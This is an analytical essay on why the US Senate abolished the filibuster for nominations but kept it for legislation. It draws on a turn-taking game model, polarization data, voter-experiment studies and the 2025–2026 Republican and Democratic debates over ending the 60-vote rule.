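An escalation in the late 1990s, when Republicans controlled the Senate and a Democrat was president, came before the Democratic filibusters of 2003. That order supports the Democrats' claim that they were responding to an earlier escalation. It does not show that their response was proportionate, and Republicans can still answer that the fight began with the Bork nomination.

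The number of judicial nominations on which the Senate refused cloture also looks fairly even between Bush and Obama, though it leaves out delay. An even record could mean that each party was copying the other, or that both wanted control of the courts regardless of what the other did. Whittington (2017), in *Partisanship, Norms and Federal Judicial Appointments*, leans toward the second explanation, arguing that both parties fight over judges because important groups in each now see the federal courts as policymakers. If he is right, more forgiveness between the parties would have delayed the fight over judges but probably not prevented it.

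## How polarization weakens restraint

In the model of two parties taking turns in power, doubling both the majority's gain from ending the veto and the minority's loss leaves the condition for restraint unchanged. The model therefore doesn't support the simplest form of the usual explanation for the loss of restraint in the Senate, which is that polarization has moved the parties so far apart that each now has too much at stake to hold back.

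Higher stakes can weaken restraint if it also rests on something that stays the same size, such as a senator's sense of obligation or the votes a party would lose by looking unfair. Suppose abolishing the veto carries a fixed penalty of 1. With a gain of 1, a loss of 1.2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a turnover probability of 0.3, abolition is worth about 0.72 before the penalty, so the majority keeps the veto. If the gain and the loss both double, abolition is worth about 1.44 and the majority goes ahead. But if abolition had a negative value to begin with, doubling the stakes would make it less attractive. Higher stakes can therefore outweigh conscience and reputation, but they do not reduce a majority's fear of what its rival would do with the same power.

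Polarization may also make parties more cohesive, shorten politicians' horizons and make each side more suspicious of the other.

### Cohesive parties

Political scientists usually measure polarization in Congress with DW-NOMINATE, which uses members' votes to place them on a scale from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The gap between the parties is the average Republican score minus the average Democratic score. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) puts the Senate gap at 0.75 in the Congress that opened in 1879 and 0.76 in each of the next two. In the early 1960s, the average member of each party stood about 0.3 from the center, according to *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (Capital News Service, 2025), so the gap was about 0.6. In the current Congress, which opened in January 2025, the Senate gap is over 0.9.

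That is the widest gap in the series, according to the political scientist Kyle Saunders in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes*. He warns that fine comparisons across centuries are uncertain, though nobody disputes the steep rise of the past fifty years. Senators in different eras voted on different questions, which is one reason for caution. *Polarization is Real (and Asymmetric)* (McCarty, Poole and colleagues, 2012) addresses this objection.

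Floor votes show the same trend. In 2025, a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3 percent of recorded votes in the two chambers, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). The previous record, from 2023, was 74.6 percent. On these party-line votes, the average Senate Republican sided with the party 96 percent of the time and the average Senate Democrat 92 percent.

Party cohesion matters because sustaining a filibuster and abolishing the filibuster each take a fixed number of votes. Suppose the Senate is divided 53 to 47, and each senator independently votes with their party with the same probability. The minority needs 41 votes to sustain a filibuster. The majority needs 50 votes to abolish the filibuster, with the vice president breaking the tie.

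| Chance that each senator votes with the party | Chance that the minority can block | Chance that the majority can abolish the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 21% |
| 96% | Over 99% | 84% |

These figures are only an illustration, because real senators do not decide independently. They show how a modest rise in loyalty can make a party-line maneuver practical. In this example, blocking becomes practical before abolition because the minority can lose six members and the majority only three. The fight over judges followed the same order, with sustained party-line filibusters from 2003 and abolition ten years later.

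Majorities also became more united on the nuclear option. In 2005, seven of the 55 Republicans promised not to support it. In 2013, three of the 55 senators in the Democratic caucus voted against it, and in 2017 none of the 52 Republicans did. This fits the argument about cohesion, but three episodes cannot show that cohesion was the cause. The provocation differed each time, and by 2017 the Senate had a precedent.

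The wider statistics have a similar weakness. De Gruyter's *“Most Polarized” US Senate is Partisan, Obstructionist and Less Deliberative* (2022) reports that Carlos Algara and Savannah Johnston found a more polarized Senate to be more partisan and obstructive. But obstruction can also raise polarization scores. If a minority votes to deny the majority a success, even on bills it does not much mind, DW-NOMINATE records a wider ideological gap.

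The loss of a veto can also make voting more partisan. Roll Call notes that confirmations have become more partisan since the Senate voted in 2013 to let a simple majority end debate on most nominees. Roll Call counts the cloture and confirmation votes on each nominee separately, and nominations accounted for 338 of Senate Republicans' 577 party-line victories in 2025. The 2025 record is therefore partly a result of the 2013 change.

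Senators who are loyal to their party on ordinary votes will not necessarily support it in ending a Senate veto. In the summer of 2026, President Trump demanded that Republicans end the filibuster to pass the SAVE America Act, a bill requiring proof of citizenship to vote. Most senators had no interest in doing so, according to Associated Press' *Senators head for the exits without meeting Trump's demands for voting bill* (2026), and the bill lacked enough Republican support.

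### Primary voters and short horizons

A senator who may lose a primary in a few months has little reason to protect a veto the party may not need for years. In the model, this makes the majority less patient, so it will hold back only if control of the Senate changes more often.

John Cornyn, a Texas Republican and once his party's second-ranking senator, faced this pressure in March 2026. He was in a runoff for his party's nomination against Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, and Trump had not yet endorsed either. Cornyn had long defended the filibuster, but now said he would support "whatever changes to Senate rules" the SAVE America Act needed, according to FOX 4's *Cornyn reverses stance on filibuster in push to pass SAVE Act*. He left the specific change open, but said in a passage quoted by The Texas Tribune that it might be a "talking filibuster", which would force opponents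 to defend their views on the floor. Paxton had earlier signaled that he might leave the race if the bill passed.

Cornyn justified the change as pre-emptive, arguing that Democrats' votes and statements had already doomed the filibuster and that "the Senate rules will change eventually, whether Republicans like it or not." Trump endorsed Paxton, and Cornyn lost in May. KSAT's *The last of the gentlemen Republicans* (2026) reported that activists thought he had not pushed hard enough for the bill. By August he had reversed his position a second time, according to Raw Story's *GOP Senator pivots on the filibuster* (2026).

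In his December farewell speech, Cornyn said it was tempting to "break the rules and smash the norms" to make the most of temporary power, but that senators had a duty to do the opposite. Texas Public Radio's *Sen. John Cornyn uses farewell speech to defend legacy, indirectly criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that a Democrat, James Talarico, had won Cornyn's seat in November.

The timing suggests that the runoff influenced Cornyn. His argument about what Democrats would do did not depend on whether he won, yet he changed his mind again after he lost. Still, he is only one senator, and he may have had other reasons.

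Evidence about primaries in general is weaker. Saunders notes that incumbents almost never lose primaries, and that the researchers who have looked hardest for a penalty on moderates keep finding only a weak one. He thinks the threat of losing a primary works mainly because politicians anticipate it. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator, lost his primary in 2026 over a five-year-old impeachment vote, and every other member of Congress saw it. Saunders's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because defeats would be rare whether the threat worked perfectly or hardly mattered.

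The pressure also failed to move enough of Cornyn's colleagues to abolish the filibuster. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that some Republican senators responded to Trump by putting their positions on the filibuster in writing. Senators have six-year terms, so most are not facing an election in any given year. Primary pressure can change the votes of the most exposed senators without producing a majority.

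### Exaggerated suspicion

In the model, a majority can have reason to abolish the veto first if it sees little more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will abolish it later. Anything that makes partisans overestimate their opponents' willingness to break rules could therefore end a veto that both sides would rather keep.

Braley, Lenz and Adjodah studied this kind of suspicion among ordinary Americans in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023). In an observational study of 1,973 people, the more partisans believed the other side was willing to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. On its own, this result could mean that people who would break a norm assume everyone else would too.

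The researchers then ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants. They told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had believed. Participants who learned this became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. Projection cannot explain that change, so the experiments are good evidence that beliefs about opponents affect people's own attitudes.

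The experiments are weaker evidence about polarization. They changed what people believed about their opponents but not the distance between the parties, so they cannot show that polarization creates the mistaken beliefs. An article about the study with the same title traces the work to a conviction that polarization and conflict are not intrinsically bad for democracy. On that view, parties could disagree sharply and still show restraint, as long as each judged the other's intentions correctly.

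The result may apply less to senators, who know their opponents personally and can study their votes, and so may misjudge them less than voters do. Their suspicion may also be justified, since both parties have used the nuclear option. Correcting a false belief can restore restraint, but if the other party does intend to abolish the veto, accurate information will only confirm senators' reasons for acting first.

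### Voters who excuse their own side

Parties might hold back if breaking a norm cost them votes. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, model a voter who cares about both policy and democratic principles. With one policy issue, the voter's payoff from a candidate is

−α(x − c)² − δM

Here x is the policy the voter likes best, c is the candidate's policy, and α is the weight the voter puts on policy. M is 1 if the candidate takes an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and δ is the weight the voter puts on democracy. If the candidates' policies are a distance D apart, some voters near the midpoint will choose the more democratic candidate whichever of the two it is. They occupy a band of width

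δ/(αD)

The band narrows as the candidates move apart. Suppose δ/α is 0.1 and voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. When the candidates are 0.2 apart, half the voters fall within the band. When they are 0.5 apart, a fifth do, and when they are at opposite ends of the scale, only a tenth do. Voters care as much about democracy as before, but voting for the other candidate now means giving up more on policy. Higher stakes can outweigh their concern for democracy, just as they can outweigh the fixed cost of abolition.

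Graham and Svolik tested the idea in August and September 2018 with 1,691 Americans, each of whom made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' parties, policies and backgrounds. In some choices, one candidate took a neutral position and the other took an undemocratic one, such as saying that a governor of the candidate's own party should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

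| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All contests | An undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote from 50.0% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 points |
| Contests with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections | Loss of 3.5 points |
| Respondents choosing between their own party and the other | Support for their own party's candidate fell from 63.1% to 54.8% |
| Simulated electorate made up of policy centrists | Loss of 12.9 points |
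| Simulated electorate made up of policy extremists | Loss of 3.0 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

The fall from 63.1 to 54.8 percent means that about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate defected. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to excuse their own side. When the candidates' policies were equally attractive, 15.9 percent of respondents abandoned the undemocratic candidate, but that share fell substantially when the policies were as far apart as possible. Because the researchers assigned the positions at random, the experiment shows that both the undemocratic position and the distance between the candidates affected people's choices.

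The researchers also studied a real election, the 2017 race for Montana's only House seat. On the eve of the vote, one candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare changes in their votes with changes among people who voted on election day. Only voters in politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by crossing party lines.

Svolik (2023), in *Voting Against Autocracy*, distinguishes vote switching, backlash and disengagement as ways voters can punish a politician. A choice between two candidates measures switching best, so it may miss supporters who would stay home. Voters may also disagree about what counts as undemocratic, a possibility that researchers in Poland examined, according to PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*. That explanation fits the American experiment poorly, because the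 vast majority of respondents had earlier rated the same practices as undemocratic.

Disagreement about what is democratic matters more for Senate vetoes, because many people think ending the filibuster would make the Senate more democratic. Even voters who care a great deal about democracy may see nothing to punish. The penalty for using the nuclear option is therefore probably smaller than the penalties in the experiment, and some voters may reward its use. If so, the threat of punishment by voters never protected the veto much, and polarization could not have weakened that protection much.

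### Why close competition does not guarantee restraint

Frequent turnover should help protect a veto, but *Insecure Majorities*, by the political scientist Frances Lee, describes an opposing effect. As Saunders summarizes her argument, control of Congress has been in doubt since 1980, after decades of Democratic dominance, so the minority does best by denying the majority successes, even on measures it does not privately oppose. Some party-line voting therefore reflects competition for control rather than ideological disagreement.

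The two claims are compatible because they concern different parties. The prospect of turnover discourages the majority from abolishing the veto, while the prospect of winning power encourages the minority to use it. The minority may also hope that the majority's failures will bring turnover sooner, a motive left out of the model because the probability of turnover is fixed there.

In the model, more frequent turnover can offset only a limited amount of extra blocking. In the earlier example with a loss of 1.5, the majority tolerated blocking until its gain from ending the veto reached 1.09. If the turnover probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, that limit rises to 1.23. Even if control changed hands every period, the limit would be only 1.35. Close competition therefore helps preserve the veto only if it raises the majority's tolerance more than it raises the minority's blocking.

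Saunders adds that the parties fear losing the majority, but most of their members hold safe seats. In 2011, 19 states had one senator from each party, and now only four do. Smart Politics' *119th Congress Smashes Record Low for Number of Split US Senate Delegations* gives an average of 16.2 such states from 1915 to 2025. Constant obstruction does little to hurt a senator from a safe state in a general election, even if the party as a whole would benefit from a less hostile Senate. Individual senators therefore have little reason to compromise, even though the fear of losing the majority gives their parties a reason to fight.

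This account fits the rise in obstruction, but polarization and close competition grew over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. A better test would compare periods or legislatures that were equally polarized but differed in how closely the parties competed for control.

### The parties around 1900

The United States has had widely separated parties before. *The 1890s throwback nature of today's politics* (Rothenberg 2021) describes partisanship from the late 1880s to the mid-1890s as comparable to today's. *Polarization Lost* (Chatfield, Jenkins and Stewart 2021) finds that the gap between the parties reached an earlier peak from 1890 to 1910, most clearly in the House, and that both chambers have since passed that peak. Yet the Senate filibuster survived those years, and the Senate had no cloture rule until 1917.

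A wide gap between the parties is therefore not enough to end a veto. One possible reason is that DW-NOMINATE's main scale misses disputes within the parties. Saunders explains that a second scale captures these disputes, and that they once included currency and regional conflicts. A majority united on most votes might still have split over one of these questions, and some of its members might have wanted to be able to filibuster it. Few such divisions appear in the voting record today, partly because party leaders avoid scheduling votes that would split their members.

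Senators also had less to fear from primary voters, because state legislatures chose most of them until direct elections began in 1914. There were no opinion surveys, so nobody can test the effects of suspicion or voter leniency in the same way. These differences are consistent with the idea that polarization weakens restraint through cohesion and electoral pressure, but one earlier period is not enough to prove it. The Senate of 1900 differed from today's in many other ways, including how much legislation a minority had the chance to block.

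The decline in polarization after 1910 also shows how cross-party alliances can return. The gap between the parties narrowed in the 1910s and then shrank steeply from the 1920s to the mid-1930s. Chatfield and colleagues trace much of the early cooperation to farm policy and tariffs. In June 1921 the Farm Bloc, a group of farm-state members from both parties, refused to let the Senate adjourn until it dealt with half a dozen farm issues. In August 2026 senators again refused to adjourn, but the Associated Press described them as a group of Republicans pressing for their own president's voting bill.

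New members contributed more to the decline in polarization than sitting members who changed how they voted. Saunders cites an estimate by the political scientist Sean Theriault that the replacement of members also accounts for about two-thirds of the modern rise. If the same holds in future, the divisions within parties that once made it difficult to abolish Senate vetoes on party-line votes will probably take several elections to return.

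## Why the filibuster on legislation has outlasted the one on nominations

The Senate has not yet abolished the filibuster on legislation, despite polarization and a proven method for doing so. It removed several smaller obstacles after 2017, and in 2025 and 2026 a president pressed his own party for months to end the legislative filibuster too. In early December 2026, most bills still needed 60 votes.

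### What the Senate removed after 2017

The blue slip lost much of its force without a Senate vote. In late 2017 Charles Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, began advancing appeals court nominees over the objections of home-state senators. In February 2019 the Senate confirmed Eric Miller to an appeals court although neither senator from his home state, Washington, had approved. Democrats kept the new practice when they took over the committee in 2021. The change applied only to appeals court nominees, and chairmen of both parties continued to honor objections to district court nominees.

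That remaining custom could still stop a nominee at the end of 2026. On December 1, WSOC-TV's *The Latest* (2026) reported that President Trump had withdrawn his nomination of Elliot Gaiser, a senior Justice Department official, to a district court in Dallas because John Cornyn of Texas objected. Cornyn had lost his primary and had about a month left in office. Trump instead nominated someone Cornyn supported.

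Other changes saved the majority time. In April 2019 Republicans set precedents that cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to two for district judges and most executive nominees below the Cabinet. In September 2025 they set another that let the Senate confirm large groups of executive nominees with a single vote, and it soon confirmed 48 at once. The group procedure does not cover judges or Cabinet members. The 60-vote rule had not applied to any of these nominees since 2013, so delay was the minority's main remaining way to oppose them. The changes did not affect the 60-vote rule on legislation.

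The Senate came closer to the legislative filibuster in May 2025, in a dispute over California's vehicle-emission standards. The Environmental Protection Agency had granted California waivers to set stricter standards than the federal ones. Under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, a simple majority of the Senate can disapprove a recent agency rule without facing a filibuster. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the waivers were not rules, which implied that a measure against them would need 60 votes. Republicans established by majority vote that the Act's procedure applied, and the Senate then disapproved three waivers. Republicans said they were only settling what an existing law covered, while Democrats called it the nuclear option. In effect, the vote made a small new exception to the 60-vote rule and left the rule in place for ordinary bills.

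### The pressure on Republicans in 2025 and 2026

Soon after the vote on Neil Gorsuch in April 2017, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter urging Mitch McConnell to preserve extended debate on legislation. That was enough senators to end a filibuster, but the letter didn't commit any of them to a vote. More than a dozen of the Republican signers were still in the Senate in August 2026, according to Roll Call. They included John Thune of South Dakota, by then the majority leader, and Mike Lee of Utah, who was leading the effort to abolish the legislative filibuster.

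Trump's campaign against the filibuster began before the SAVE America Act, the voting bill that later became its focus. In October 2025 Republicans were discussing whether to drop the filibuster to pass a spending plan. The next month, after breakfast with Trump, Thune told reporters that ending it was "not happening", according to DeStefano in *Talarico Calls Filibuster a "Jim Crow Relic"*. In late July 2026 Trump wrote that Thune should not let the Senate "leave town" until it had passed the voting bill or, "far better still", ended the filibuster. Cole quotes the post in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*.

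Thune answered that he did not have the votes. When Trump insisted that the votes existed, Thune said that "must be a different form of math". Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so four firm opponents within the party were enough to stop the change.

There may have been far more than four opponents. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, regretted that "the other 25 or 30 people" who opposed abolition would not say so, which left the impression that only four or five opposed it. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania put the number at "at least 10 or 14". Each figure is one senator's impression of his colleagues, and Cramer had an interest in seeming less isolated. But public statements probably did understate the opposition, because once four senators had taken a public stand, a fifth would have angered Trump without changing the result.

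In July, John Curtis of Utah wrote in the *Wall Street Journal*, "Under no circumstance will I support any effort to end or alter the filibuster." He took this position because he expected the next majority to destroy the agenda of any party that abolished the veto. Such a broad public pledge makes it more embarrassing for him to change his mind.

Other senators had changed their positions on the filibuster. Lee abandoned the position he took in 2017, and Cornyn dropped his defense of the filibuster in March 2026. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, ran in 2022 on ending the filibuster but called that stance "horribly wrong" four years later. McCormick said in October 2025 that a senator's view should be the same in the majority as in the minority, but when asked in 2026 whether he was among the Republican opponents of abolition, he answered, "well, I don't know". The three Republicans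 moved toward abolition while their party was in the majority, and Fetterman moved away from it while his party was in the minority. Their statements after the majority changes hands will be better evidence of their convictions.

Cole also reports that McCormick could be persuaded by "a really big agenda", including faster permits for construction, but thought the SAVE America Act too small by itself because "once you do it, you can't undo it". He had earlier worried that Democrats would use a simple majority to make Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico states and to add justices to the Supreme Court. His reasoning is close to the model of two parties taking turns in power, in which the majority weighs its gain against its later loss.

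### The majority elected in November 2026

Democrats won nine Republican-held seats in the midterm elections and will hold 56 from January 3, 2027. That is their largest majority since 2009 (Greene, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, 2026), but it is four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills.

On December 1 the caucus kept Charles Schumer as its leader by 38 votes to 12. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, had called the filibuster antidemocratic, while Schumer had avoided the subject since the election. After his victory Schumer told reporters, "It's something we are going to discuss at great length in our caucus," and said the talks would begin very soon, according to Shutt and Figueroa's *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*. The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised—by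 Chuck Schumer* fairly described this as neither a pledge to abolish the filibuster nor a complete dodge.

Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, so Democrats need 51 votes and can lose only five of their own. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026), a reform group's December 4 commentary, names four members of the caucus who publicly oppose outright abolition: Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and the independent Angus King. Two incoming senators may join them. *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (Townhall, 2026) relays posts saying that Josh Turek of Iowa opposes full elimination and that Roy Cooper of North Carolina supports the filibuster "right now because it protects us from bad legislation". If all six voted no, abolition would fail by one vote. Cooper's "right now" is a weak commitment because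 he spoke while Republicans still controlled the Senate. Townhall, a conservative site, expects him to give way under pressure.

A narrower change, the talking filibuster, has better prospects. Warner, Rosen and King were in the caucus in January 2022 when 48 senators backed one for voting-rights legislation. The proposal failed because Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided with Republicans, as Mesa (2026) recounts in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Turek also favors a talking filibuster, and Van Hollen offers it as one option. Opponents would have to keep speaking on the floor to block a bill, which would take time and draw publicity. But this would also use up the majority's floor time, and the threat to talk might still be enough to stop a bill.

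Van Hollen asked colleagues to decide what level of obstruction would justify changing the rule. In the model, a minority can lose its veto because it does not know how much blocking the majority will tolerate. A published limit would reduce that risk, but it would also encourage the minority to block right up to the limit, and senators would have to agree on how to measure obstruction. The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell* (2026) cites the rise in cloture motions from 44 in 1973–74 to 266 in 2023–24 as evidence of paralysis. But those totals include motions on nominees, whom a simple majority can now confirm, so they do not measure how often a minority blocked legislation.

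Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, proposed a package in October that would keep the 60-vote threshold. According to Mesa, it would cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. The sponsors need 67 votes and want a vote before Daines leaves in January.

### Lee's case for abolishing first and Thune's answer

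Responding to Schumer's announcement, Lee argued in a post reproduced by Twitchy (2026), a conservative site, that if Democrats were going to abolish the filibuster in January, Republicans should do it at once. Before losing their majorities, they could then pass the SAVE America Act and the REINS Act, which would require Congress to approve major regulations. The conservative activist Mark Meckler had made a similar case after the election and added that Trump should veto every attempt at reversal for two years.

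Thune replied that Democrats might one day try to "steal the car", but that Republicans would not "hand them the keys". He argued that if Republicans ended the filibuster themselves, they would share responsibility for whatever Democrats later passed. Democrats would be solely responsible for the results if they ended it alone, and a later Republican majority would also enact its program by simple majority. Thune expected policy to go "back and forth every couple of years".

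In the model, Lee's reasoning holds if Democrats are certain to abolish the veto. That was doubtful on December 1, when Schumer had promised only a discussion and the votes for abolition were uncertain. Thune's answer also includes the blame that falls on the party that moves first, which the simple model omits. He also needed 50 Republican votes to end it, and he still didn't have them after the election.

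Trump's veto power affected the two parties very differently. It made abolishing the filibuster more attractive to Republicans in December 2026. They held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to repeal their new laws before January 2029. A party about to lose Congress rarely has such protection for the laws it passes in its last weeks, so a party that wanted those laws lost a lot when Thune refused to abolish the filibuster.

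Trump's veto makes abolishing the filibuster less attractive to Democrats. A bill he vetoes needs 67 votes in the Senate if every senator votes, with or without the filibuster, and any bill that can survive his veto there can also survive a filibuster. Ending the filibuster would therefore produce new laws only where Trump will sign a bill that at least 41 senators want to block. There may be a few such bills, since Trump has spoken of deals on health care and immigration, but a deal with him would probably win some Republican votes in the Senate.

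A short calculation shows when Democrats would do better to wait. Let e be the value to them of two years without the filibuster while Trump is president. If they wait, they give up e but can still abolish the filibuster in 2029, provided they then have the votes. Acting in 2027 hurts them if Republicans win Congress and the presidency in 2028 and would have kept the filibuster. Let r be the chance of that Republican victory, k the chance that Republicans would then keep the filibuster, L the Democrats' loss over the following two years, and d the discount factor. Counting only those two years, acting in 2027 pays if

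e > d·r·k·L

Suppose, for illustration, that d = 0.9, r = 0.3, k = 0.5 and L = 1.5. Abolishing the filibuster now is then better for Democrats than waiting only if e is more than about 0.20. If abolition would be worth 1 with a friendly president, Trump's veto has to remove about four-fifths of that value before waiting is better. If Democrats raise their estimate of k to 0.8, they should wait unless e is above 0.32. If they are sure Republicans will abolish the filibuster anyway, k is 0 and even a tiny gain is worth taking now. The Republican refusal of 2025 and 2026 therefore matters to Democrats because it is evidence that k is well above zero.

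The legislative filibuster has survived partly for political reasons. Greg Casar, who chairs the House Progressive Caucus, wants to send Trump an ambitious bill every week and campaign in 2028 on the ones he vetoes. Truthdig's *Veto This* reports that Brian Schatz, in line to become the Senate's majority whip, thinks Democrats should not spend their energy on bills Trump is "guaranteed to veto". Elizabeth Warren would first make Republicans vote on popular measures, then get rid of the filibuster if they block them, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). Democrats can already campaign against Republican senators after a failed cloture vote. Abolishing the filibuster would let them campaign against Trump's veto as well, but that is a smaller gain than a new law.

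### Why the legislative filibuster has survived

Senators most often defend the legislative filibuster by saying they fear what the next majority would do without it. Curtis and Thune gave this reason, as did McCormick before he softened his position, and Andy Kim of New Jersey called a rule change "a double-edged sword". Fetterman says the filibuster protected the country from what Trump could have done with a simple majority. But majorities had the same reason for caution in 2013 and 2017, and they still ended the 60-vote threshold for nominees. Fear of losing power can explain the difference only if the later loss, relative to the immediate gain, is larger for laws than for appointments.

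A judicial seat filled by one party is no longer available to the other, so one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. When the gain and loss are equal, the model predicts abolition of the filibuster however often power changes hands. Repeated reversals of tax or environmental law, by contrast, can leave both sides worse off, which is the harm Thune described as "back and forth". This matters more than the fact that judges serve for life while Congress can repeal a law, because life tenure raises a party's loss from the other side's judges as well as its gain from its own.

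This explanation does not fully account for executive nominees. The 2013 vote covered them too, even though they usually leave office with the president who chose them. Like judges, they are confirmed without a vote in the House. Republicans controlled the House in 2013, so ending the filibuster on bills would have gained Democrats little, while ending it on nominees let them fill posts immediately. Some laws are also hard to reverse. A new state would be permanent, and Congress could not simply dismiss the justices appointed to an enlarged Supreme Court. McCormick said he feared these laws, so the prospect of the least reversible legislation may be what most deters Republicans from abolishing the filibuster.

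One party has held both Congress and the presidency in three periods since the 2013 vote: 2017–18, 2021–22 and 2025–26. The filibuster on legislation survived all of them. The majority began with 52, 50 and 53 senators, so with the vice president's vote it could lose two, none and three. A few senators who preferred to keep the filibuster were enough to save it each time. Manchin may have liked it because it pushed his leaders toward bills closer to his own views. That motive fits a handful of moderates better than it fits the ten or more Republicans McCormick counted against abolition in 2026. If his count or Cramer's was roughly right, Thune was well short of the votes for abolition, and fear of a later Democratic majority more plausibly explains why so many conservatives resisted their own president.

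Budget reconciliation also reduces the temptation to end the legislative filibuster, because it lets a simple majority pass bills on taxes and spending, within strict limits. Republicans used it in 2025 to pass the "big, beautiful" law, the centerpiece of Trump's domestic program, and Schumer said on December 1 that it would be one way to act without Republicans. Before 2013, nominations had no similar route apart from recess appointments. The limits on reconciliation also help explain which bills cause fights over the filibuster. A requirement that voters prove their citizenship is not a budget measure. The Senate's Parliamentarian ruled in 2021 that a higher minimum wage did not qualify either, as Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* recalls. Van Hollen now uses the minimum wage as his example of why the rule must change.

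The explanations overlap, but they differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | In 2027, with Trump's veto | When one party next holds Congress and the presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the next majority | The filibuster survives, because Democrats would gain little by ending it | It survives if the majority expects to lose power soon and trusts its rival to keep the rule; otherwise it is in danger |
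| Pivotal senators who prefer the veto | Abolition narrowly fails, though a talking filibuster or a carve-out could pass | It survives a narrow majority but may not survive a wide one |
| Other routes, such as reconciliation | Democrats put their main economic proposals into a budget bill, even if Trump will veto it | It survives while the majority's main goals concern taxes and spending; a goal outside the budget leads to a carve-out |
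| Differences between appointments and laws | It survives, while the Senate may speed up confirmations further | It survives for ordinary bills, and the hardest fights are over laws that are difficult to reverse |

If the legislative filibuster survives in 2027, that would tell us little about which explanation is right, because all of them predict it. But abolition that year would suggest that Democrats cared more about showing their voters a fight than about passing laws, or that they were convinced Republicans would end the filibuster at their next chance.

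A party with the presidency, the House and 55 or more senators would be a better test of the legislative filibuster. It would have much to gain from abolition, and a few reluctant members could not stop it. In *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*, Phillips (2026) reports that Sarah Binder, an expert on Senate procedure at the Brookings Institution, said during an earlier Democratic debate that abolition might be only a matter of time. She pointed out that the Senate had never restored the filibuster for nominees after ending it. Abolition seems more likely to start with a carve-out for one important bill, since some senators who oppose abolition have already voted for a carve-out.

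## Attempts to secure unwritten vetoes, in the Senate and abroad

If a carve-out for one important bill could lead to the end of the legislative filibuster, senators who value it have reason to want firmer protection than their colleagues' restraint. Politicians have tried truces, public pledges, written rules, delays before a change takes effect, and neutral referees. Some reformers would go further and take the contested power away from both parties. One case from the European Community and one from the United Kingdom show how unwritten vetoes fared over several decades.

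### Truces and public pledges

In a truce, the minority blocks less and the majority stops threatening to abolish the veto. Neither has to trust the other's motives, as long as each can see what the other does and can still respond. The Senate's 2005 agreement and its truce of July 2013 covered particular nominees, so both sides could check what happened to them. Promises about future conduct, such as those in the truce of January 2011, were often harder to check, because each side judged for itself whether the other had kept them.

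A public pledge puts a politician's reputation at stake, but this works only if people will punish a broken promise. A senator's primary voters may instead demand that the senator break it. Mike Lee signed the 2017 letter and still turned against the filibuster. The 2026 pledges are firmer and leave less room for reinterpretation, but they bind only the people who made them, and the Senate's membership changes at every election.

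### Writing the norm into rules or law

Codifying a norm means enacting its content as law or as a formal rule. In *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, Gould (2021) expects this to help mainly by making the consequences of a breach worse. A court may be able to punish the offender, and even without a court, voters may judge lawbreaking more harshly than breaking a custom. A written rule can also settle doubtful cases. For example, the Twenty-Second Amendment specified how the two-term limit applies to presidents who have served part of someone else's term. Those who have served more than two years of it can win only one election.

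It is hard to find the right time to write a norm into law. Before anyone breaks the norm, legislators have more urgent business. Reformers proposed presidential term limits more than 200 times, but Congress acted only after Franklin Roosevelt had broken the two-term custom. Once someone has broken a norm, the party that benefits can usually block a law against it. The best opportunity therefore comes after the norm-breaker has left office and power has changed hands. Congress began serious work on term limits within months of Roosevelt's death in 1945, and the effort gained momentum when Republicans won both chambers in 1946. After President Trump broke several norms in his first term, legislators proposed laws to restore them, including one requiring presidents to publish their tax returns, but none passed while he was in office.

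Codification can also weaken a norm. If a court strikes down the new law or reads it narrowly, officials can claim judicial approval for conduct that the old norm condemned. People may treat anything the text leaves out as acceptable. In Gould's example, if a law banned presidents from trading securities, a president could have a relative do the trading and then point out that the law allowed it. People can even use a precise text as a guide to evasion. Some employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a huge fraud, used accounting standards this way.

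Written norms are also harder to change when circumstances change. Presidents once stayed in the country throughout their time in office, but no law required this, so they could drop the custom when communications improved. *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* describes such practices as "inherently provisional", since they are weaker than law and depend on political conditions. It treats each norm as one of many possible ways to carry out a constitutional principle. The blue slip, for example, is one way to carry out the Senate's power of "advice and consent". A law that fixed one version of a norm might outlast the conditions that made people accept it.

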